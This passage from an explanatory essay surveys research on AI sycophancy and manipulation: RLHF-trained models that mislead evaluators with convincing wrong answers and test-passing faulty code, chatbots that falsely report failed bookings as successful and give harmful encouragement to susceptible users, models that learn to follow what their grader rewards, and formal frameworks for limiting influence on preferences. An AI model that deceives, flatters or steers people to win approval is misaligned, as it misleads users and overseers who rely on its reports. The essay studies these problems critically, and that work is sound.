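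Praise can raise people's approval of a computer even when they know the praise is meaningless. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a 1997 experiment by B.J. Fogg and Clifford Nass in which people played a guessing game with a computer that praised them. The experimenters repeatedly told some players that the praise had nothing to do with how well they played. Compared with players who got generic feedback, these players still enjoyed the game more and thought the computer was more competent. A computer trained on their ratings would have learned to flatter.

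### Wrong answers that people approve

Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) had found some evidence that RLHF may make language models more sycophantic. Two experiments from 2024 went further, with models that are small by current standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model picked one of two answers and argued for it. Its reward came either from a model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments or from a general reward model trained on votes from a website where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for the second task. They had noticed that people check code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed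 the two simplest tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
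| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed, which makes it possible to work out where the extra approval came from. Approving a wrong output adds to both approval and errors. Approving a right one adds to approval but reduces errors. With constant accuracy, therefore,

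change in approved wrong outputs = (change in approval + change in errors) / 2

as a share of all outputs. That comes to about 11, 8 and 14 points for the three rows of the table. Nearly all of the extra approval went to wrong outputs, and with the task-specific reward people approved fewer right answers than before. In that case the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

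After RLHF, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and cited more convincing evidence, some of it made up. Wrong programs were harder to read, and many passed the evaluators' own tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors judging outputs after RLHF, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Evaluators also spent as long on the new outputs as on the old ones, so laziness can't explain it either. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself.

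The time limit probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read in three minutes. Evaluators had to rely on the argument they were shown, and might have done better with an hour. Their beliefs about which answer was right changed while their preferences stayed the same, since they wanted the right answer throughout and earned more for finding it.

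### Treating susceptible users differently

Companies can also train on feedback from users, such as a thumbs up or down, which is free to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models as the users. Their chatbots gave emotional support, booked travel, advised users who were considering something harmful, and discussed politics. In each setting, some or all of the simulated users rewarded bad behavior. For example, users booking travel couldn't check whether a booking had gone through, and they gave low ratings when the assistant admitted that it had failed.

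Within a few rounds of training, a model that was almost entirely well-behaved at first learned to give such users what they rewarded. It told them that failed bookings had succeeded and endorsed harmful choices they were inclined to make. In the emotional-support setting, the researchers then made only some users willing to reward harmful encouragement. When just 2% were willing, the model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and behaved properly with everyone else.

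It may seem odd that so small a group could affect training. The chatbot's average approval is

0.02 × approval from susceptible users + 0.98 × approval from all others

If the chatbot had to treat all users alike, pleasing the susceptible 2% at the expense of the rest would lower its score. But if something in the conversation distinguishes the two groups, training can raise the chatbot's score with susceptible users without affecting its score with the others. The size of the susceptible group then determines how often training encounters such users, but not whether pleasing them raises the score. In this experiment, the users' background descriptions distinguished the groups. Most of the tests described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without that description.

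The obvious remedies worked only partly. Adding standard safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking at all. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. They showed no change when only 2% of users were susceptible, because behavior that appears with so few users hardly affects an average over ordinary conversations.

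No real users took part, so the experiment shows how training on exploitable ratings affects an AI, not how common such ratings are. Williams and colleagues answer that an AI can learn to target exploitable users even if they are a small minority. This is fair if those users rate consistently and can be identified from their conversations. Paid annotators are harder to target because the AI usually knows nothing about them as individuals, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

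In one setting, the simulated users were undecided about taking a harmful step, and those who took it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the step. The researchers call this setup unrealistic, but of these experiments it comes closest to an AI winning approval by changing what people decide to do, rather than by telling them what they already want to hear.

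### What real users reward

Real people give higher ratings to an AI that takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study of personal conflicts mentioned earlier, first compared 11 AI models with human advisers. The models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than the human advisers did. When a Reddit community had judged a poster in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

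Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared responses that supported the user with responses that didn't. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict and read one response. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of a supportive response, in points on a 1-to-7 scale.

| | Imagined conflict, varied tone | Imagined conflict, varied source | Own conflict, live chat |
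|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

"Varied source" means that the researchers told some people the response came from a human and others that it came from an AI. People rated the response lower when told it came from an AI, but it influenced their view of the conflict just as much. A warmer or more neutral tone didn't change that influence either.

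The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on user satisfaction rewards sycophancy and has probably already made models more sycophantic. The experiments support the first claim better than the second, because the researchers didn't train any models. The size of the incentive is also uncertain. The researchers told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so the difference in ratings combines a liking for support with a dislike of condemnation. Users might have rated a tactful AI that raised the other person's point of view nearly as highly as the flattering one. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral responses as agreement.

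Participants also rated a single response or conversation, whereas annotators usually choose between two responses. A person who sees flattery beside a thoughtful objection might notice what the flattery leaves out, or might enjoy the flattery more by contrast. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that the incentive to flatter may be weaker outside personal conflicts.

The supportive responses changed people's answers on a rating scale and also what they wrote to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 50% of those who had received support apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who hadn't. The support had probably weakened their wish to make amends, at least for the moment. The researchers didn't measure it again later, and they explained the manipulation to participants in the live study afterwards.

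### Models that follow their grader

In the experiments by Wen and Williams, training strengthened particular habits that happened to win approval. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its *grader* rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores an AI's outputs, usually an automated process for coding tasks. A model that aims to satisfy the grader behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy its developer whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

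*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated them by changing what the models believed. The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where finishing a coding task meant breaking a promise to be honest.

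The contrast between grader and leadership is essential, since a model that learns only that the grader likes something may do it because it infers that users like it too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been less reliable, because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test.

The models were unfinished versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

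| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues mostly report such differences in log-odds, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% can't move much further:

earlier version: logit(0.40) − logit(0.24) ≈ 0.7

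later version: logit(0.87) − logit(0.09) ≈ 4.2

The gap between the rates is more informative than the individual rates. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, perhaps because they all discussed honesty.

The same pattern appeared, less consistently, in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership. When the documents set users against leadership and left the grader out, the results changed little. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please users, leadership or the grader, and in short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. In another experiment, an open model's average shift in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points after the model learned to cheat on tests.

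Other models from 2026 show signs of this. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, such unwritten reasoning grew during training.

None of these graders was a person whose mind could change. The o3 experiment shows a model becoming more responsive to what it predicts will earn reward, but does not show it trying to change what earns reward. If the grader is human, influencing that person is one way to earn more. A model that has learned to satisfy its grader in general could find this method without having practiced any particular way of influencing people.

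### Preferences as part of the state

If an AI can change what people want, the developer has to decide which of those people's preferences the AI should satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. An *influenceable reward function* is a formal description of human preferences that the AI's actions can change.

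The usual model of an AI's decisions, a Markov decision process, consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's preferences to what can change. Their version has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world, such as which holiday a person has booked
- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, each written θ
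- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a turns world s and mind θ into world s′ and mind θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in state θ puts on that step

Here θ covers everything that affects the person's evaluation, including beliefs, moods and tastes. One action can change both the world and θ, and the same event can be worth different amounts under different θ. "Maximize the reward" is therefore an incomplete instruction unless it specifies which θ to use for the evaluation.

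Suppose a person values a quiet holiday at 6 and a busy one at 2, and an AI will book one of them. Before booking, the AI can give a presentation that would make the person value the quiet holiday at 1 and the busy one at 9.

| What the AI does | Value by initial preferences | Value by final preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Books the quiet holiday | 6 | 6 |
| Books the busy holiday | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the presentation, then books the busy holiday | 2 | 9 |
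| Gives the presentation, then books the quiet holiday | 6 | 1 |

Scoring by final preferences rewards the AI for the presentation, since 9 is higher than 6. Scoring by initial preferences discourages changing the person's mind and booking the busy holiday, since 2 is lower than 6. But it also gives full marks to the last row, where the AI changes the person's mind and then sends them on a holiday they now value at 1, so the AI has no reason to consider how the person feels afterwards.

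Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table applies them to the holiday example, assuming that without the AI the person would keep their preferences and book the quiet holiday.

| Objective | Which preferences count | Holiday booked | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Busy, after the presentation | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
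| Final reward | Those at the end | Busy, after the presentation | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those at the start | Quiet | Ignores any later change of mind |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Quiet | Gives no credit for helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Quiet | Forbids useful influence along with harmful influence |
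| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Quiet, if the trip comes later | Still rewards tricks that pay off at once, and plans badly |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Someone has to decide what is correct |
| Unambiguous improvement | All possible ones, each of which must find the result at least as good as having no AI | Quiet | Often permits nothing new |

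The length of time over which an AI maximizes reward can change these results. Suppose the presentation is tedious and reduces the person's reward by 4 points. With one holiday ahead, total real-time reward is 9 − 4 = 5 with the presentation and 6 without it, so the AI skips it. With two holidays ahead, the totals are 18 − 4 = 14 and 12, so the AI gives the presentation. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two preference states and a one-way change between them. If the person's average reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, influencing the person always yields more total reward over a long enough horizon.

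A short horizon isn't safe either, because some influence is rewarded immediately and does its damage later. Clickbait gets clicks right away but later makes people trust the site less, and a system that optimizes only one step ahead doesn't account for that loss of trust. Avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences can even push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An AI that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to write, and keep encouraging him after he wants to stop.

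Unambiguous improvement is the most cautious objective that still allows some influence. In the holiday example, it rules out the busy holiday because the person rates it below the quiet one under their original preferences. It would allow a third holiday, such as a quiet village with a weekly festival, if the person rated it 7 under their original preferences and 5 under their changed ones, compared with 6 and 1 for the quiet holiday. But people whose possible preferences conflict sharply will rarely have such an option.

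Current systems are mostly at the permissive end of the table. Carroll and colleagues liken recommender systems that maximize clicks over time to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken RLHF to final reward, because annotators judge a response after reading it, when any flattery or show of authority has already influenced them. Later in 2024, two members of the team worked with Williams on the user-feedback experiments, which extended this concern from simple examples to language models. Those experiments measured how the chatbots behaved, not whether anyone's preferences changed.

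### When the presentation is simply true

Now suppose the presentation was one accurate sentence saying that builders will be drilling next to the quiet hotel all summer. The person's valuations change as before, from 6 and 2 to 1 and 9. Final preferences now seem the right ones to use, since an AI that serves the initial preferences books a room beside a building site. The four objectives that picked the quiet holiday by protecting people from influence still do so here, even though the influence is now accurate information.

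The numbers are identical in the two stories, so no rule based only on the numbers can permit one and forbid the other. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where retelling the story with the same mathematics can make bad influence look good. A designer therefore has to judge which changes are legitimate.

One possible reply is that the drilling never changed the person's preferences. They wanted peace all along, and learned that the quiet hotel wouldn't provide it. If the model kept beliefs separate from tastes, the AI could serve people's original tastes, combined with accurate beliefs. This works well for the drilling example, but less well if a truthful presentation describes a street carnival and the person discovers, or decides, that they would love to be there. It also leaves open which true facts to mention and how to present them. Both wordings of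 the disease problem were true, and a travel assistant could move many customers toward a busy resort without saying anything false, by describing the nightlife first and the noise last.

### Learning processes that an AI can rig

An AI that learns people's preferences while acting on them can also make its job easier by steering what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who will take up whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 and being a doctor gives 1. The child can ask either parent, and the answer determines the child's goal.

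Let h be the full history of what the AI does and observes, and let π be its policy, the way it chooses actions. A learning process assigns a probability P(R | h) to each possible reward function R. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that such a process should have.

A process is *unriggable* if the AI can't shift what it will learn on average. From any point onward, the sum

Σ_h P(h | π) × (average reward function learned from h)

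must be the same for every policy π.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if it only uncovers something that the world has already settled. Each possible world μ must come with its own probabilities for the right reward function, and the history must matter only as evidence about which world is the real one:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Whether asking a parent has these properties depends on what the parents would say.

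| What the child knows about the parents | Type of learning |
|---|---|
| They agree, with equal chances of "banker" and "doctor" | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

When the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact. When the child knows that they disagree, choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the career. If the parents' answers are independent, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't change the odds. But if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent still decides the result, so the right career isn't settled before the child asks.

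An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the AI can reverse the goal, so that its goal is for the opposing side to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The AI will reverse the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

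Riggable learning can be worse. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either career. A child who already knows she will say "banker" will still ask her, because becoming a banker then earns 10 − 1 = 9 points, more than the 1 point from becoming a doctor. An AI may also avoid learning. In a small simulated world, both parents would have said "doctor," so the AI asked neither of them, remained undecided and went for the banker's money. It earned 4.9 points by its own measure, which weighted the two careers equally, but −0.1 by the doctor's standard.

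Uninfluenceability prevents all of this. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that given a rich enough set of possible worlds, any unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that produces the same reward functions on average, and therefore the same best behavior.

They also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer can tell the AI to maximize the reward function that people would have written down an hour later if nobody had turned the AI on. The AI can still write its own version, but that is no evidence of what people would have written. In the holiday example, the AI would use the values the person would have given without the presentation, and book the quiet holiday. This approach is close to the natural-shifts objective and has the same drawback, because without the AI the person might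 never have heard about the builders.

The protection also makes correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the AI can influence the people who modify it. Designers would therefore have to decide much more in advance, including what counts as asking.

### What the models assume about measurement

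Both theories treat preferences as something a designer could in principle write down. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every possible reward function and how its actions change them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because choosing an objective is hard even with perfect knowledge. That argument is sound, but it leaves out a difficulty from the psychology of constructed preferences. A person who has never thought about holidays may not value the quiet one at 6 or at any other number until someone asks. Their answer could still be uninfluenceable in the formal sense if the designer fixed the question, its wording and its timing before the AI acted, but the designer's wording would then help decide what the person counts as wanting. In the simulated world, the researchers treated the mother's answer as correct only because the default plan was to ask her.

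Several of the objectives also require knowing what would have happened if the AI had done nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to define in practice. A booking assistant, for example, has to describe the hotels somehow, and every description puts something first.

Comparing 9 with 6 is also a problem, because the two numbers come from different states of mind. The usual RLHF formula can't put them on a common scale, because it depends only on differences in value. After the presentation, the person prefers the busy holiday by 8 points. Values of 1 and 9 fit that, but so do −3 and 5, and both pairs lead to the same choices. If the busy holiday is worth 5 rather than 9, an AI that maximizes final reward would skip the presentation, because 5 is less than 6. Ratings give a level as well as a difference, but an exciting presentation might also change how generously people use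 the scale.

The result also depends on which point in time counts as "final". If the new preference fades, as the change in the students' ratings of job features did within a week, the person may give the busy holiday a value of 9 when the AI books it but only 2 by the time they arrive. The presentation would then seem like a success if judged by a thumbs up at booking, but a mistake if judged by a rating on the last day of the trip.

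## Proposals and rules for acceptable influence

A booking assistant can't present hotels without choosing an order, a wording and a default. Doctors face the same problem when they describe an operation. They can give the survival rate or the death rate, and if they give both, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing a frame on purpose isn't manipulation, because the patient would have received some frame anyway.

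The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in March 2026, answers this with a story about a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what Jones did.

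Because no presentation is neutral, a design can't be condemned just for influencing people. But the designer still needs a reason for choosing one presentation over another, and having to choose one isn't a reason for any particular choice. Presentations also differ in how strongly they influence people and whether they always do so in the same direction. A booking site that lists hotels in random order still influences each customer, but it doesn't steer them all toward the hotel that pays the highest commission.

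Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that this would rule out useful systems. Software that picks the order of math exercises is meant to change what students believe, and people can ask a recommender system to get them interested in mathematics.

### Five tests for manipulation

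One common test of whether influence is acceptable is whether it is hidden. The philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The argument for this test is that people can't consent to or resist influence they don't notice. Carroll and colleagues also think that manipulation probably has to be covert. On their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't.

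Influence can be manipulative without being hidden. When a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows exactly what is going on and can still say no, so the nagging is neither covert nor coercive, yet most people would call it manipulative. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user. That definition fits the shopping adviser with secret instructions to promote a bad fitness tracker, but not the teenager, whose aim is obvious. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

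Openness is also hard to apply to AI. A user may not know how a system was trained, what instructions it has, or even that an AI is involved, and it's unclear which of these the user has to know for the influence to count as open. Disclosure doesn't always remove the influence either, since the slanted writing assistant shifted the opinions of people who had been warned about it.

Another test is whether the influence works by giving people reasons. Giving people reasons treats them as able to make up their own minds, and the test explains why a subliminal advertisement is worse than an argument. But few manipulators bypass reasoning completely. Someone who exaggerates the benefits of a plan, for example, wants the listener to think about those benefits. A stricter test that allowed only rational argument would rule out dressing up for an interview and showing people graphic pictures of the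 dangers of smoking.

True statements can also manipulate. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a person who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. One account of manipulation covers this case by setting a standard for attention, just as truth is the standard for beliefs. You give the crashes more attention than their relevance deserves. Applying that standard to an AI summary, though, requires someone to decide how much attention each fact deserves.

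A test based on the influencer's aim explains what was wrong with Jones's bump, and it separates a deliberate slant from an accident. AI complicates this test because a system can learn to influence people without anyone wanting it to. Carroll and colleagues distinguish between incentive and intent. An AI has an incentive to change a person if doing so is one way to increase its reward. It has intent, in their sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness. They suggest that we might detect intent by changing how the system's actions affect people and seeing whether it adapts to keep its influence, but they admit that researchers disagree about how to measure intent.

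Suppose software tries out thousands of notifications and keeps whichever ones make people stay longest. It may settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them, although the software has no intentions and its designer never thought of those messages. The philosopher Michael Klenk's account of manipulation handles this case better than accounts that require intent. He argues that manipulators are careless about whether their influence gives people reasons to do what the manipulator wants. A designer who rewards whatever keeps people on the site, and never checks how it does so, is careless in this way.

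Harm is the most practical test because it is what regulators and users usually worry about. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Applying this to a recommender system requires deciding what "without it" means. The alternative could be random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer.

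Manipulation can also help people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. She is better off, and Irving may have been right to do it, but a test based only on harm can't explain why it would have been better to find another way.

The last test is whether the person endorses the influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, have its recommender take the answer into account, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. This leaves the judgment to the person affected, but the influence itself can cause them to approve. In the holiday example, a person whose tastes were changed by a presentation gives the busy resort a 9 and would presumably thank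 the assistant. Asking beforehand as well helps, though people can't judge in advance changes they haven't imagined.

Some philosophers have concluded from counterexamples like these that manipulation has no strict definition. Shlomo Cohen argues that cases only resemble the clear examples to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the particular feature that made people complain and asking whether that feature is a problem. This works well for AI products, because a designer can find out whether an assistant hides a commission, leaves out drawbacks or invents deadlines without first defining manipulation.

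### Standards for a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers shouldn't be trying to satisfy preferences. It points out that RLHF doesn't really do this even now, because developers ask annotators whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally enjoy it. The answers are evidence about a standard, much as a dog show judge's scores are evidence about the breed standard rather than about which dog the judge would like to own.

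Preferences also make a poor target because they change. Someone may take up a new way of life, or stop wanting things they could never get. Their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so giving them accurate beliefs, as with the drilling next to the hotel, can't settle which set the AI should serve.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that an AI should meet the standards that suit its role. For a narrow tool, these depend on the task. For a general assistant, they start from what we expect of a good human assistant, who

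- doesn't claim to be certain what a person wants, or assume that a preference in one setting applies in another
- recognizes that some choices are hard, helps the person understand them, and doesn't pretend to know which option is best
- respects the person's values, which can matter more than an immediate request, and lets them develop without manipulation
- respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

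The second of these is the most relevant to constructed preferences. A person choosing between two careers may have no preference yet. An AI that must score every outcome will still treat one career as better, and may steer the person toward it.

An AI with a score for everything also has a reason to influence its own instructions. Let c be the instruction in force and s the state of the world. If the AI's goal is the total reward

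U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

then it benefits when people ask for things that earn more. Suppose it can earn 6 points by writing a detailed report and 9 by writing a short summary. It then gains 3 points by persuading a user who wants a report to ask for a summary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest an AI that compares outcomes only when the sequence of instructions is the same. It would still prefer a good report to a bad one, but would have no preference between being asked for a report and being asked for a summary, and so no reason to change the user's request. They say it remains unclear how to build this at scale.

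They also ask who should set the standards. A traditional answer is to add up everyone's preferences. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a decision-maker and all the people affected satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and share the same beliefs, and the decision-maker prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

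Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's preferences are often incomplete and hard to compare, that nobody could compute the best outcome for all of humanity, and that an AI built to pursue it would concentrate enormous power. Adding up answers can also give the wrong result when the question is too narrow. If developers ask users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but that majority shouldn't be able to override the copyright holders' claim.

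Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of AI. They favor the more demanding view of fairness, on which developers must be able to justify the standards to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, not just show that everyone benefits. If people haven't reached an agreement, an AI could follow the one they would hypothetically reach. When a system hardly affects anyone else, people can simply use different systems. The authors expect systems that affect others to be the hard cases, but they think people will find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a ranking of all outcomes.

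This proposal gives a sensible answer for people who haven't made up their minds, which preference satisfaction can't do. But it doesn't define manipulation. Under it, a good assistant lets values change through "normatively acceptable" exploration and reflection, and people will disagree about what that includes. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Julia Li (2026) adds that when communities have to work out and communicate their own values, the result depends on their resources. Groups with little time, money or organization could end up with worse standards, which would add to existing inequality.

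### Governing how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to specify which changes in preference are acceptable. Drawing on Slovic and others, they describe people as having preferences in four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They treat alignment as a control problem, in which an AI acts repeatedly on a system that changes in response. At each time t, their model includes

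- x_t, the state of the world, such as which hotel rooms are free
- θ_t, the person's preferences in all their layers
- b_t, the person's beliefs about the world
- a_t, the AI's action, such as booking a room
- m_t, the way the interaction presents information, frames options and asks questions.

Together these determine the probabilities of what comes next:

(x_{t+1}, θ_{t+1}, b_{t+1}) ~ P(· | x_t, θ_t, b_t, a_t, m_t)

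The model of influenceable reward functions combined beliefs and tastes in one variable and had no separate term for presentation. Separating all three lets a designer ask whether a customer switched hotels because they learned about the drilling or because the other hotel came first in the list. Kanwal and Tran make designers and institutions responsible for the presentation, m, and let the AI's training determine the action, a. That division suits a booking site with a fixed layout better than a chatbot, because each sentence a chatbot writes is both an action and a presentation.

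The AI's goal is the person's well-being over the whole interaction history τ. Nobody can observe this directly, so the AI works with an estimate. It may raise the estimate only in ways that satisfy five conditions, which Kanwal and Tran call *meta-preferences*.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. For example, a person may want more income to support their family, but the longer hours could undermine the family life they wanted to support. If D measures how much the layers disagree in a given situation s, the condition is

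Σ γᵗ D(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

where ε is the total conflict allowed and γ can give less weight to conflict further in the future. This condition alone is risky. An AI could satisfy it by making the person care less about their family. It could also avoid telling people uncomfortable truths, since someone who learns that their job harms others will feel more conflict than before.

*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person doesn't regret what happened when they look back with their final preferences θ_T:

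D_regret(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

This has the same weakness as the endorsement test, because the AI can influence θ_T. Kanwal and Tran note that the result depends on when one asks, and suggest that the person could endorse the outcome over a period of time instead of at a single moment.

*Bounded influence* limits how far the AI moves a person's preferences from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap at time t is the distance between the average preferences under the AI's policy π and under the baseline π₀:

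Δ_t = distance(average θ_t under π, average θ_t under π₀)

The condition caps both the sum of the gaps and each gap:

Σ Δ_t ≤ B and Δ_t ≤ δ

Suppose someone's liking for busy holidays would stay at 5 out of 10 under the baseline, and the designer sets B = 1 and δ = 0.7.

| | Gap at steps 1 to 4 | Sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift that fades | 0.6, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Slow shift that lasts | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.8 | No |

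The sum grows for as long as the shift persists, so it usefully counts a lasting change in preference more heavily than a momentary one. The cap on each gap doesn't limit the speed of change, which is what Kanwal and Tran intend it to do. Both shifts in the table peak at 0.6, although one is much faster. Limiting speed would require comparing each gap with the one before. Averaging also hides some influence. If an AI is equally likely to move a person up to 8 or down to 2, the average stays at 5 and the measured influence is zero.

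*Epistemic integrity* requires that the person's factual errors don't grow, on average, for any belief that affects their preferences:

average error(b_{t+1}) ≤ error(b_t)

Telling the customer about the drilling satisfies this condition. Telling a nervous traveler only about plane crashes violates it if the traveler comes to overestimate the risk of flying. But both wordings of the disease problem can leave a person with equally accurate beliefs, so the condition doesn't prevent framing effects.

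*Empowerment under uncertainty* applies when an AI doesn't know what someone wants or when their preferences are unstable. The less certain the AI is, the more it should preserve the person's options instead of acting on its best guess. For example, a booking assistant that isn't sure what a customer wants could reserve a refundable room. Researchers often measure empowerment by how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Someone with four actions that reliably lead to four different outcomes has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment, and someone left with two such actions has one bit.

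Each condition partly makes up for weaknesses in the others. For instance, bounded influence limits an AI that removes inner conflict by changing someone's values. The conditions also allow more than the objective of unambiguous improvement, which Kanwal and Tran criticize because doing nothing always satisfies it. But someone has to choose the layers, distance measures, limits and baseline. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that these are partly moral choices, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone whose preferences result from addiction or discrimination. The AI also has to infer θ and b from what people say and do. The framework is best understood as a list of what developers would have to measure and decide, and nobody has yet shown that it works on a real system.

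### Approval depends on the question too

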